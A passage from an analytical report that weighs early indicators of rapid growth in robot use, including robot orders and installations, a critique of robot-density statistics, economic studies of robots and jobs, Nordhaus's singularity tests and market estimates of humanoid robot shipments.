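The robot industry expects installations to grow 7 percent a year, which would double them in about ten years. That is far slower than the growth in Binder's model. The forecast is weak evidence against an imminent surge. Robot makers see their orders before anyone else does, but forecasters who missed half of a rise that was already under way would probably miss the start of a larger one too.

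### If installations doubled in 2027

Suppose that 2026 turns out as IFR forecasts and that installations then double in 2027, from 655,000 to 1.31 million. To find the effect on the stock, we need to know how many robots IFR would remove. In 2027 it would drop those installed in 2015, about 254,000 if we ignore Japan's separate method. For 2025 the published growth rates imply about 190,000 removals, so 220,000 is a reasonable guess for 2026. In millions:

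End of 2026: 5.00 + 0.66 − 0.22 = 5.44

End of 2027: 5.44 + 1.31 − 0.25 = 6.50

If installations doubled, the stock would grow by 19 percent in 2027, compared with 8 percent if installations grew by 7 percent. The stock's doubling time would fall from about nine years to four. The change would be clear in the stock figure but much clearer in installations, where a 100 percent rise would be more than three times the 2021 rebound.

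IFR would publish both numbers in late September 2028. The June release would give an early look at the United States, which accounts for only 6 percent of the world's installations. If installations doubled again in 2028, factories would install close to two million more robots in the nine months before the 2027 figures came out, and a government that waited for the report would learn of the first doubling three-quarters of the way through the second.

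The stock can keep rising when installations turn down. In 2019, installations fell by 12 percent while the stock rose by 12 percent, according to IFR (2020). In the European Union, installations fell by 11 percent in 2025, but IFR's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026) reported that the stock reached a record 700,000 that year.

### Orders in Japan and North America

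Orders should move before installations because, after a factory orders a robot, the maker has to build it and an integrator has to fit it into a production line, which takes months. Order figures also come out sooner. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) publishes its members' orders, production and shipments about three weeks after each quarter ends.

Those members received orders for 67,003 robots in July to September 2026, 36 percent more than a year earlier, according to JARA's quarterly statistics, *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026). The value of the orders rose by 47 percent to a record ¥325 billion, but shipments rose by only 5 percent, to 50,403 robots. Because orders exceeded shipments by a third, shipments ought to rise sharply in the first half of 2027. If they do not, customers have probably cancelled orders, or ordered early to secure a place in the queue.

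The release also allows a small test of whether orders lead. Orders had risen year on year for nine straight quarters and shipments for seven, so orders turned up in the third quarter of 2024 and shipments about six months later, in the first quarter of 2025. The worldwide count also turned up in 2025. Someone following Japanese orders could have noticed the change in late 2024, almost two years before IFR reported it.

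This is encouraging, but it is only one turning point, and the match with the world total may be partly luck. More than half of the robots installed in China in 2025 came from Chinese makers, whose orders do not appear in JARA's figures. Orders to Japanese makers also did not predict installations in Japan, which fell by 19 percent in 2025. Japanese makers export about four-fifths of the robots they ship, so their orders depend mostly on factories abroad.

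JARA also counts more kinds of machines than IFR, including chip mounters, which place electronic components on circuit boards. IFR excludes these as dedicated equipment. Robots exported for this job made up a tenth of the units shipped in the third quarter, but 39 percent of the value of shipments and nearly two-thirds of the growth in that value. JARA cites AI-related investment as one reason to expect the market to keep growing, and new servers need many circuit boards.

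North American order figures come from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group. According to A3 figures cited in O'Shei's *Robot orders shift away from automotive assembly* (2026), companies ordered 10,989 robots in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.8 percent. *Компании Северной Америки заказали на четверть больше промышленных роботов* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, reports the same rise and adds that most of the buyers were in the United States. At that rate, orders would double in a little over three years, while Japanese orders, growing at 36 percent, would double in just over two. The 2021 rebound was about as fast but ended within a year.

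Carmakers ordered only 7.5 percent more robots than a year earlier, while makers of car parts ordered 90 percent more. Orders from the semiconductor and electronics industry rose by 98 percent. Orders for collaborative robots, lighter arms that can work beside people without a safety cage, rose by 56 percent and made up nearly 17 percent of the total.

O'Shei reads this as a shift towards factories that often change their production lines and so need robots that are easy to reprogram. If that is right, it could be an early effect of better AI, because such factories were hard to automate with arms that repeat fixed movements. A simpler explanation for the electronics orders is that companies are buying robots for the chip plants and server factories they are building to supply data centres. In both Japan and North America, part of the growth in orders probably comes from demand for AI hardware,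 which would rise whether or not AI had begun to do any manual work.

The data cannot yet show whether orders lead installations in North America. A3's president, Jeff Burnstein, said in Beijing in August 2026 that orders had grown by 6.6 percent in the first nine months of 2025, according to a transcript in 华尔街见闻's *美国自动化促进协会主席谈北美机器人趋势* (2026). Installations in the United States, Canada and Mexico together grew by about 9 percent over the whole of 2025, according to IFR. The two rates are fairly close, but both are for 2025, and annual data cannot show a lead of a few months. The strong orders of 2026 are a better test. If orders lead, North American installations should grow much faster in 2026 or 2027 than they did in 2025. IFR will publish those figures in September 2027 and 2028.

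The association's order figures may also cover only about three-quarters of the market. It recorded orders for about 8,800 robots in the third quarter of 2025, while IFR's count for the region averaged nearly 12,000 installations a quarter that year. Like IFR's survey, the order figures would leave out robots that a company built for itself.

### China's monthly output

Every month, China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes the number of industrial robots made in the country. Since China installs more robots than all other countries combined, this is in principle the most useful of the faster series. Its totals are much higher than the IFR's count of robots installed in China, and journalists sometimes treat the difference as a contradiction.

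Output includes robots made in China for export, robots still in warehouses, and robots that foreign brands build in their Chinese factories. Installations include imported robots but not exports. The official output category probably also includes simpler machines than IFR's definition allows. The closest comparison in IFR's data is the 195,000 robots that Chinese brands installed in China in 2025, though that figure excludes their sales abroad.

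A sustained acceleration in China's robot output would be a more useful early warning than the level of output. It would show up months before IFR's report, and it would cover the country where a surge in production could be largest. It would still need to be checked against exports and inventories, because if output doubled while installations at home and abroad did not, Chinese makers would be stockpiling robots.

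### Service and laboratory robots

IFR runs a second survey for service robots, where many new uses of AI should appear. Makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24 percent, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Nearly half, 117,500, moved goods in warehouses, factories and hospitals or made deliveries. Hospitality robots came second and cleaning robots third. Humanoids were a small part of the total. Households bought another 34 million robots, mostly for chores such as cleaning floors.

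At 24 percent a year, sales would double in a little over three years, compared with almost seven for industrial robots at their 2025 rate. But this survey is much less reliable than the industrial one. The figures come from 238 suppliers, while IFR knows of more than 900 producers and does not scale the results up to the whole industry. The set of suppliers also changes from year to year, so IFR strongly discourages comparisons between editions. Growth within one edition is safer to use because IFR asks each company for two years of sales at once.

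The survey omits some machines that would matter in an expansion. IFR leaves out military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones, Müller explains. In a few categories, such as search and rescue, it includes machines that a person controls remotely. Rental also complicates the figures, because a supplier that rents out its robots can put more of them to work without a matching rise in sales. Suppliers had more than 24,500 robots out on service contracts in 2024, up 31 percent, according to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025), and this is already the main business model in the United States.

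AI systems that designed experiments would need laboratory robots to carry them out, but IFR publishes no total for these robots. The closest category is robots for diagnostics and medical laboratory analysis, whose sales rose by 610 percent in 2024, according to IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*. That growth must have been from a low base, since makers sold only about 16,700 medical robots of all kinds that year, up 91 percent from 2023. Sales of medical robots rose by another 19 percent in 2025, mainly because of surgical robots.

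Arms in research laboratories can also appear in the industrial survey, under "education, research and development". A chart by Jurkat and colleagues suggests that this class held roughly 14,000 robots in 2019, outside Japan and Russia. For this estimate, they had to spread the robots with no known industry across all the classes. The count also includes arms that universities use to teach robot programming.

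## Robots per worker: national densities and what followed when robot use rose

At the end of 2025, South Korea had 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing, more than any other country. IFR publishes this ratio, called robot density, every year, and journalists and politicians use it to rank countries by how far they have automated. Density can change a great deal even if nothing changes in any factory, because it depends on counts of both workers and robots. Economists have found that productivity rose where robots spread, but they disagree about the effect on jobs. The effects they measured were too small and slow to make density useful for forecasting.

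### How the ratio works

IFR calculates:

density = 10,000 × robots in operation / people employed in manufacturing

According to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026), the robot count is the operational stock, and the worker count comes from the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the EU's statistics office and national offices. Our World in Data's figures are per 1,000 employees, so they are a tenth of IFR's.

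Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reports most of the 2025 densities. The figures for earlier years come from IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), Müller, and an April 2026 IFR release.

| | 2023, as published in November 2024 | 2024, as published in September 2025 | 2024, as published in April 2026 | 2025, as published in November 2026 |
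|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | – | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 567 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 177 | 132 | 152 |

Sweden (392) and Denmark (352) rank directly after Japan, and the United States is eighth, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

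Robot density rises when the number of workers falls, even if factories buy no robots. Suppose a country has 100,000 robots and 2 million manufacturing workers, which gives a density of 500 robots per 10,000 workers. If a recession costs 200,000 of those workers their jobs, density rises to 556 with the same robots. The effect is extreme where automation is nearly complete, since a factory with 500 robots and one employee would have a density of five million.

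Small countries with few kinds of industry can also have very high robot densities. Singapore has so few manufacturing workers that a modest number of robots puts it second. According to IFR, its electronics industry had 75 percent of those robots in 2019. Singapore's density therefore mostly reflects one highly automated industry, while a large country with chip factories also has clothing workshops and food plants that lower its average.

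### China's fall from third place to 22nd

In November 2024, IFR announced that China had overtaken Germany and Japan to become the third most automated country, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers. The next edition raised the figure to 567. In April 2026, IFR replaced the 567 with 166 for the same year, and China dropped to 22nd.

Dividing the robot stock by the density gives the number of workers that IFR must have used, so anyone can check what changed. China's stock was about 1.76 million robots at the end of 2023 and, according to Müller, 2,027,190 a year later.

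2023: 1,760,000 / 470 × 10,000 ≈ 37 million workers

2024, first version: 2,027,190 / 567 × 10,000 ≈ 35.8 million workers

2024, revised: 2,027,190 / 166 × 10,000 ≈ 122 million workers

The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, did the first of these calculations before the revision and looked for the source of the 37 million. The closest match in the Chinese statistical yearbook was a line for "urban non-private units", which listed 35,778,000 manufacturing employees in 2023. This category survives from the planned economy and excludes private and rural companies, which now employ most of China's factory workers. The 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. The implied workforces for other countries looked reasonable, and the American figure of 12.9 million agrees with official employment data.

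IFR then revised its figure to 166, citing updated data from China's statistics bureau. The blogger ameliakmichael had estimated 167 and noted how close the two numbers were, but the match is partly luck. The blogger's estimate was for 2023 and left out the self-employed, while IFR's figure is for 2024 and seems to include them, since 105 million employees and 18 million self-employed make 123 million. Without the self-employed, China's density for 2024 would have been 193, a difference as large as the growth IFR later reported for all of 2025.

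In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, Demaitre (2026) reports that Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the correction as better data and said people would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power. Jeff Burnstein of A3 expected China to catch up quickly at its current pace of adoption. The revision did not change the number of robots in China, which is still the largest in the world. That number matters more than the ratio for anticipating growth in physical output, because a country's capacity depends on how many machines it has, not on its rank.

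### The world average and South Korea

China's new workforce figure also lowered the world average. With a world stock of 4.66 million robots, a density of 177 implies 263 million manufacturing workers, and a density of 132 implies 353 million. China accounts for about 86 million of the 90 million difference. The headline world density fell from the 162 reported in November 2024 to the 132 reported in April 2026, while the stock of robots grew by 9 percent.

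The rise to 152 in 2025 is also suspicious. If the robot stock grew by 9 percent and employment stayed the same, density should have risen from 132 to about 144. The world average rose by 15 percent, yet density rose by only about 10 percent in Asia, 5 percent in North America and 4 percent in the European Union. This could happen only if density changed dramatically in the rest of the world, employment shifted sharply towards countries with many robots, or the statisticians changed their data. A change in the data is most likely. The new average implies roughly 20 million fewer manufacturing workers than the April figure did.

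South Korea's density fell by 13 percent, from 1,220 to 1,066 robots per 10,000 workers, although IFR (2026) attributed the new ranking to "accelerating automation". A loss of robots cannot explain the drop. The country held 8.4 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2024, or about 392,000 robots, so a density of 1,220 implies 3.2 million workers. With the same workforce, a density of 1,066 would mean a stock of about 342,000. Since Korean factories installed 30,000 new robots in 2025, some 80,000 old ones would have had to be retired. IFR assumes that robots stay in service for twelve years, so those 80,000 would have been installed in 2013, when all of Asia and Australia installed only 99,000 (IFR, *Executive summary World Robotics 2024 Industrial Robots*, 2024).

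The number of workers must have changed instead, and the 2024 figure is probably the odd one. Density jumped 21 percent that year, but Korea's 31,000 installations could have raised its robot stock by 9 percent at most. Without 2024, density rose from 1,012 to 1,066 in two years. That is under 3 percent a year, about what one would expect in a country where installations have been flat since 2019.

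IFR's older figures do not always match its newer ones either. It originally reported Singapore's 2019 density as 918, the highest in the world. Its April 2026 release put Singapore at 818 after growth of 13 percent a year since 2019, which implies a 2019 density of only about 440. IFR also originally ranked China 15th for 2019, but said in 2024 that China had entered the top ten in 2019. A long series compiled from press releases would therefore show rises and falls that never happened.

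Robot density is also published seven weeks after the September figures for the stock of robots. It adds no new information about robots, and it introduces errors from the count of workers.

### Productivity and jobs where robots spread

The best-known study of robots and productivity is *Robots at Work* (2018), by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels. It combines IFR's figures with data on output and hours worked for 14 industries in 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. An industry might buy robots when it is already growing fast, so a simple comparison could mislead. Graetz and Michaels therefore looked at which jobs in 1980 consisted of tasks that robots could later do, such as welding, and at how much reaching and handling each industry's work involved. Industries with more of this work had a stronger reason to buy robots, however fast they were growing.

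In "Robots at Work", Graetz and Michaels found that the spread of robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or about 5 percent over 14 years. Robots also lowered prices and had no significant effect on total hours worked, though the share of hours worked by low-skilled people fell. The gains seemed to shrink as an industry added more robots.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reached a bleaker result for American workers in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which people travel to work, and calculated how exposed each one was to robots from 1990 to 2007:

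E<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> s<sub>ci</sub> × P<sub>i</sub>

Here s<sub>ci</sub> is the share of zone c's workers who were in industry i at the start, and P<sub>i</sub> is the number of robots that industry i added per thousand workers, minus those it needed to keep up with its own growth. If a fifth of a zone's workers made cars, and carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers while other industries added none, the zone's exposure would be two robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot adoption in the same industries in five European countries to separate the effect of better robots from that of American business conditions.

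Each additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by about 0.8 percent in the exposed zone, compared with other zones. The estimated national effects are about half as large, 0.2 points and 0.4 percent, because other places gain from cheaper goods. The national employment estimate is equivalent to roughly three jobs lost for each robot, or some 400,000 jobs over the period.

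In Germany, which had far more robots per worker, total employment did not fall. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used a similar method for 1994 to 2014 and also followed individual workers. Manufacturing jobs disappeared, but new jobs in business services offset the loss. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation, and the losses fell on young people whom factories did not hire. Output per worker rose in the exposed regions, and labour's share of income fell.

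Japanese evidence is more favourable still. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) uses the Japanese association's records of robot shipments from 1978 to 2017, including prices. The prices of welding and assembly robots fell at different rates, so some industries had more reason than others to buy. Where robots became cheaper, the numbers of robots and workers both rose.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. A firm that buys robots may hire more people because it takes customers from rivals without them. *Robots and Firms* (Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employed about 10 percent more people. But firms without robots lost jobs, which a study of adopters alone would not show. Institutions also matter, and German employers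 may have found it easier to retrain workers than to dismiss them.

Newer research extends beyond factories. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers and kept them longer. Monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident gets out of bed, accounted for much of this. Japan has a severe shortage of carers, so the result may not hold where workers are easy to find. IFR published a position paper on employment, productivity and competitiveness, *The Impact of Robots*, in August 2026, but its members sell robots and have an interest in its conclusions.

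### Why density does not predict growth

The studies estimate the average effect of robots years after firms installed them. A forecast would need both the timing and the size of the rise in output, and these results don't give a lead time. Graetz and Michaels compare the beginning and end of a 14-year period, so their estimate would be the same whether productivity rose one year or ten years after the robots arrived.

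Comparisons between industries or regions also remove any change common to all of them. This is sensible for isolating the effect of robots, but the estimates would not show a general acceleration of the economy, which an early warning would need to detect.

The Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots were larger and more productive than the others even before they adopted them. A rise in robot density might therefore be a result of good business conditions rather than an early sign of them.

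Even a large rise in robot use would be hard to detect in employment figures. The United States had about 392,000 industrial robots at the end of 2024, or about 2.4 per thousand workers across the economy. If that number doubled, Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate implies that the share of people with jobs would fall by half a percentage point. That share fell by more than four points in the recession that began in late 2007. The half-point figure is a rough extrapolation, since their estimate is for older robots that repeated fixed movements. Robots that could do most manual jobs might have far larger effects, which the estimate could not predict.

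The recent record of individual countries is no better. American density rose 35 percent, from 228 in 2019 to 307 in 2024, while output per hour in American manufacturing barely grew. South Korea has one of the highest densities in the world, but its factories install no more robots than they did in 2019. IFR thinks Korean demand may pick up in 2027 because of new investment by carmakers. Samantha Mou of the research firm Interact Analysis told Demaitre that markets with many robots per worker tend to grow more slowly than those with few.

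### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

An alternative to counting robots is to look for the effects that very productive machines should have on the economy. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of such tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He uses "singularity" to mean a point after which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply and keep accelerating.

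In his model this depends on how easily capital, meaning machines, software and buildings, can replace labour. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with competitive markets, capital's share of income is

capital share = a × (K / Y)<sup>(σ − 1) / σ</sup>

where K is the capital stock, Y is yearly output and a is a constant. Suppose machines become so cheap that capital doubles relative to output, starting from a capital share of 40 percent. If σ is 1.25, the share rises to 46 percent. If σ is 0.8, it falls to 34 percent, because labour becomes the scarce input and its owners collect more of the income. Growth can keep accelerating only in the first case, when σ is above 1.

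An economy approaching a singularity should therefore show several changes together. Productivity growth should speed up. Capital should grow faster than output and take a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up more and more of that capital. The prices of capital goods should fall at an increasing rate. Wages should also grow faster, because the remaining workers have more and more equipment.

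Nordhaus applied the tests to American data and found that most failed. Productivity growth had slowed, and the prices of capital goods were not falling any faster than before. Two tests passed, because capital's share of income had risen and information technology made up a growing part of the capital stock. When Nordhaus extended those trends forward, a singularity was still many decades away.

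American data for 2025 are similar. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour in businesses outside farming rose 1.9 percent, slightly below the average since 1947. At that rate, it would double in 37 years. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of nearly 5 percent according to the first estimates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That pace would double output per hour in about 14 years if it lasted, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

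Labour's share of income in the same businesses fell to about 54 percent, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. It had been above 60 percent for most of the period from 1950 to 2000. The fall passes Nordhaus's test for capital's share, but it began around 2000, long before AI could have caused it, and economists also attribute it to foreign competition and the market power of large companies. A falling labour share would be much stronger evidence if productivity were also accelerating.

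The test for information technology has a similar weakness, because the boom in data centres raises the share of capital in computers whether or not those computers direct any manual work.

The wage test could fail in the situation that matters most, when robots can do whatever people do. Nordhaus's model assumes that workers always contribute something machines cannot fully replace. In Binder's model, robots can replace them fully, so nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of a robot that did the same job. Wages might then stagnate or fall while output grew rapidly, so slow wage growth would not be evidence either way.

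Productivity can also be misleading early in a change. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (Kristina McElheran and colleagues, 2025) studied tens of thousands of American manufacturers using census data from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, as they bought equipment, retrained staff and reorganised production, and older firms had the largest losses. Early adopters did better later. If many factories went through this dip together, national productivity could weaken just as AI began to spread through them.

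These measures mostly move with an expansion or after it, but they are available quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first productivity estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends, so a government would probably see an acceleration in productivity months before IFR released that year's robot density. It would need to look at manufacturing and construction separately, since AI that only wrote software and handled paperwork could also raise the national productivity figure.

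## Estimates of humanoid robot shipments

Market research firms estimate that makers shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and between 19,000 and 25,000 in the first half of 2026. Shipments were doubling about every six months. These firms publish their counts within about three months, much sooner than the IFR releases its annual survey. But the firms disagree about the number of robots and, more seriously, about who buys them.

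### The counts side by side

The research firm Omdia estimates that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped in 2025, according to TechNode. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that roughly 16,000 were produced. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives the same number for installations. The highest of these estimates, more than 18,000, is from IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

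Smart Analytics Global, a research firm in California, counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 for the same period, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

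Two Chinese industry groups report much higher totals. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance puts half-year shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 puts China's half-year shipments at over 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

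| Counter | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR (industrial and professional use) | about 7,000 | – | – |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI (production) | about 16,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint | about 16,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |
| IDC | over 18,000 | nearly 25,000 | – |
| SAG | – | 19,100 | – |
| Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers) | – | over 30,000 | – |
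| Committee of 100 (China) | – | over 40,000 | – |

The Committee of 100's figure is twice SAG's, although both put Chinese makers' share of the market at 97 percent. The industry groups may count small educational machines that the research firms leave out, and they also benefit from reporting a large number.

### How the firms count

IDC's *The Rise of Humanoid Robots* acknowledges that the market has no standard benchmark. A team in China tracks about 90 percent of the world's shipments, maker by maker. Comparing the firms' figures for individual makers therefore shows where their totals diverge. For the first half of 2026:

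| | SAG | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| All other makers | 4,800 | 5,800 | 11,400 |
| Total | 19,100 | 22,500 | 25,000 |

Counterpoint's total here is inferred from the 43.1 percent share it gives AgiBot. IDC's total is the highest only because it includes about twice as many robots from the smaller makers. IDC may be more willing to count small models, or it may know of more small firms. Its inclusion of wheeled humanoids probably doesn't explain the difference, because Counterpoint's ranking also includes Galbot, which makes a wheeled robot for factories.

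Company statements also influence the estimates. Omdia first put Unitree's 2025 shipments at 4,200, and Counterpoint's 27 percent share implies about 4,300, but Unitree announced more than 5,500. Omdia apparently raised its estimate after this announcement. By June 2026, *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) was citing Omdia for more than 5,000 shipments each from AgiBot and Unitree.

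Research firms' estimates also influence the figures companies give. In September AgiBot told Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, that it had shipped more than 8,600 robots in the first half of the year, or 35 percent of the market, which matches IDC's report (*机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树*, 2026). A month later it gave figures of 9,700 robots and 43.1 percent and credited them to Counterpoint, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot must know how many robots it shipped. If it quotes whichever estimate is convenient, its agreement with a research firm is not independent confirmation.

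Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot are consistent with the company's reported production. They add up to about 19,400 robots from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and AgiBot says it had built 20,000 in total by that month.

The firms also use "shipments" and "installations" loosely. In January Counterpoint called its 16,000 robots for 2025 installations. In August it forecast 50,000 shipments for 2026 and described this as growth of 210 percent:

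50,000 / 3.1 ≈ 16,100

The same 16,000 robots had become shipments.

### The IFR survey

IFR's new humanoid survey uses one questionnaire and one definition for all makers. It invited every supplier to report its 2025 figures between early February and 9 March 2026. Participants receive the results free, and IFR promises never to rank companies or reveal any company's data. Makers therefore have less reason to exaggerate than they do with research firms that publish rankings, but outsiders cannot compare a maker's answers with its public statements.

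IFR's total of about 7,000 is roughly half of Omdia's estimate and two-fifths of IDC's. Part of the gap arises because IFR excludes consumer, military and remotely controlled machines. Participation is voluntary, so some makers may not have answered. IFR has published only one annual total, which is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

### What one cheap product can do to the total

On 8 November 2026 the Chinese company PrimeBOT announced that it had built its 10,000th "personal robot". *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company had reached 5,000 only two weeks earlier. The robots start at 19,999 yuan, or about $3,000, and PrimeBOT hopes to sell them to homes, shops and schools. The first customers received theirs on 1 October, so shipment counts for the first nine months of the year cannot include these robots.

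If every other maker ships as many humanoids in the fourth quarter as in the third, Counterpoint's count will stay at 16,000 without PrimeBOT's robots and rise by 63 percent with all 10,000 of them. IFR would leave out any that PrimeBOT sold to consumers. The count also depends on whether it covers robots built or robots delivered, since PrimeBOT's milestone refers to production.

Revenue is harder to inflate in this way. Ten thousand PrimeBOT robots would add 40 percent to IDC's count of humanoids for the first half of 2026, but only about 4 percent to their total value of $740 million.

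The same mixture of cheap and expensive models makes prices hard to interpret. Koetsier reports that IDC's average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, and takes this as a sign that humanoids are becoming more affordable. But CGTN reports that IDC put revenue for all of 2025 at about $440 million, or about $24,000 per robot. Together, these figures imply an average of about $20,000 in the second half of 2025. The average price therefore fell steeply and then rose by half, which probably reflects which models sold in each period more than any change in production costs. Morgan Stanley's average for 2025, which Chan cites, is $46,000.

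### Fast doubling from a small base

SAG's count for the first half of 2025 was 5,100, according to GDN Online (2026), and shipments rose by 272 percent in the following year. The doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(3.72) ≈ 0.53 years, or 6.3 months.

Counterpoint's growth of nearly 300 percent gives six months, and IDC's 432 percent gives five, against almost seven years for installations of industrial robots.

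Growth seems to have slowed since. Counterpoint's count averaged 11,000 a quarter in the first half of 2026 and reached 16,000 in the third quarter. The midpoints of those two periods are four and a half months apart:

T = 4.5 × ln 2 / ln(16 / 11) ≈ 8.3 months.

More than half of that increase came from UBTECH, a Chinese maker whose customers are mainly car and electronics factories. It shipped about 1,000 robots in the first half, or 4.4 percent of the market, and nearly 3,200 in the third quarter, or 19.8 percent. AgiBot's third-quarter shipments were slightly below its quarterly average for the first half. A few large orders at UBTECH could account for most of the growth in the world total.

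Humanoid shipments are also small compared with industrial robot installations. Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, or about 300,000 every six months. Counterpoint's 22,000 humanoids are about 7 percent of that six-month figure.

Denain and Rivière call the base of humanoid robots tiny and anomalous. A few extra workshops and enthusiastic customers are enough to raise production from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, but going from 500,000 to a million takes new factories and suppliers. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, so their demand is weak evidence of how many robots employers would buy to do manual work. If the trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider this figure much more speculative than their other extrapolations. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more. Manufacturers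 built about 81,000 of those in 2025, with production doubling every ten months, and customers use them for inspection and security.

They add that the humanoid trend has some value as evidence. Humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage, and makers have hardly begun to invest in highly automated production lines. Third-quarter shipments were equivalent to about 64,000 a year. If they doubled every six months, they would match IFR's forecast of 655,000 industrial robots for 2026 in about 20 months. At the slower doubling time of 8.3 months, it would take a little over two years. Growth to that level would be much harder to dismiss, because laboratories and entertainers could hardly absorb so many robots.

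### Who buys them

Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, performance, data production and research together accounted for more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. Robots for data production perform tasks that developers record to train AI models. Service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops, made up about 19 percent of shipments, manufacturing 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics 5 percent. SAG found that industrial and commercial applications accounted for more than 70 percent, up from about 50 percent a year earlier.

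SAG's and Counterpoint's figures can both be right only if "commercial" covers more than useful work in a business, because Counterpoint's shares for service, manufacturing and logistics add up to only 37 percent. Companies that hire out dancing robots or buy robots to collect data are also commercial customers. If SAG counted a little over half of Counterpoint's entertainment, data and research robots as commercial, its total would reach 70 percent.

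Unitree provides a test of this explanation, because both firms give it 31 percent of the market. SAG says research, education and performance are an important part of Unitree's business, and Counterpoint says the company is particularly strong in research and education. If half of Unitree's robots went to such customers, those robots alone would make up about 15 percent of world shipments, leaving less than 15 percent for every other maker's research, performance and data robots. That is hard to believe, because AgiBot's X2 sells widely to companies that rent out robots for shows in China. SAG therefore almost certainly counts some entertainment robots as "commercial".

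The two firms therefore seem to classify robots differently, one by the kind of customer that pays and the other by what the robot does. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for tracking physical automation. Its shares for manufacturing and logistics come to about 4,000 robots in six months, equal to a little over 1 percent of the number of industrial robots that factories install in that time. Even that figure may overstate useful work, because some of these robots were in pilot projects.

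IDC's figures support Counterpoint's. Research and education, performances and government data centres accounted for 69 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. Shipments for all other uses rose from about 2,900 robots in all of 2025 to about 7,700 in the first half of 2026. This shift is better evidence of a real change than the growth in total shipments, and all three firms report a change in the same direction.

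Shops and public places may adopt humanoid robots before factories do. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to theme parks, retail and other public settings, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with UBTECH's surge unless UBTECH has many customers outside factories. Zhang reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, also expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than industry. Robots that greet visitors may be profitable, but they don't add to the capacity of factories or building firms.

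### State orders, rentals and a possible bubble

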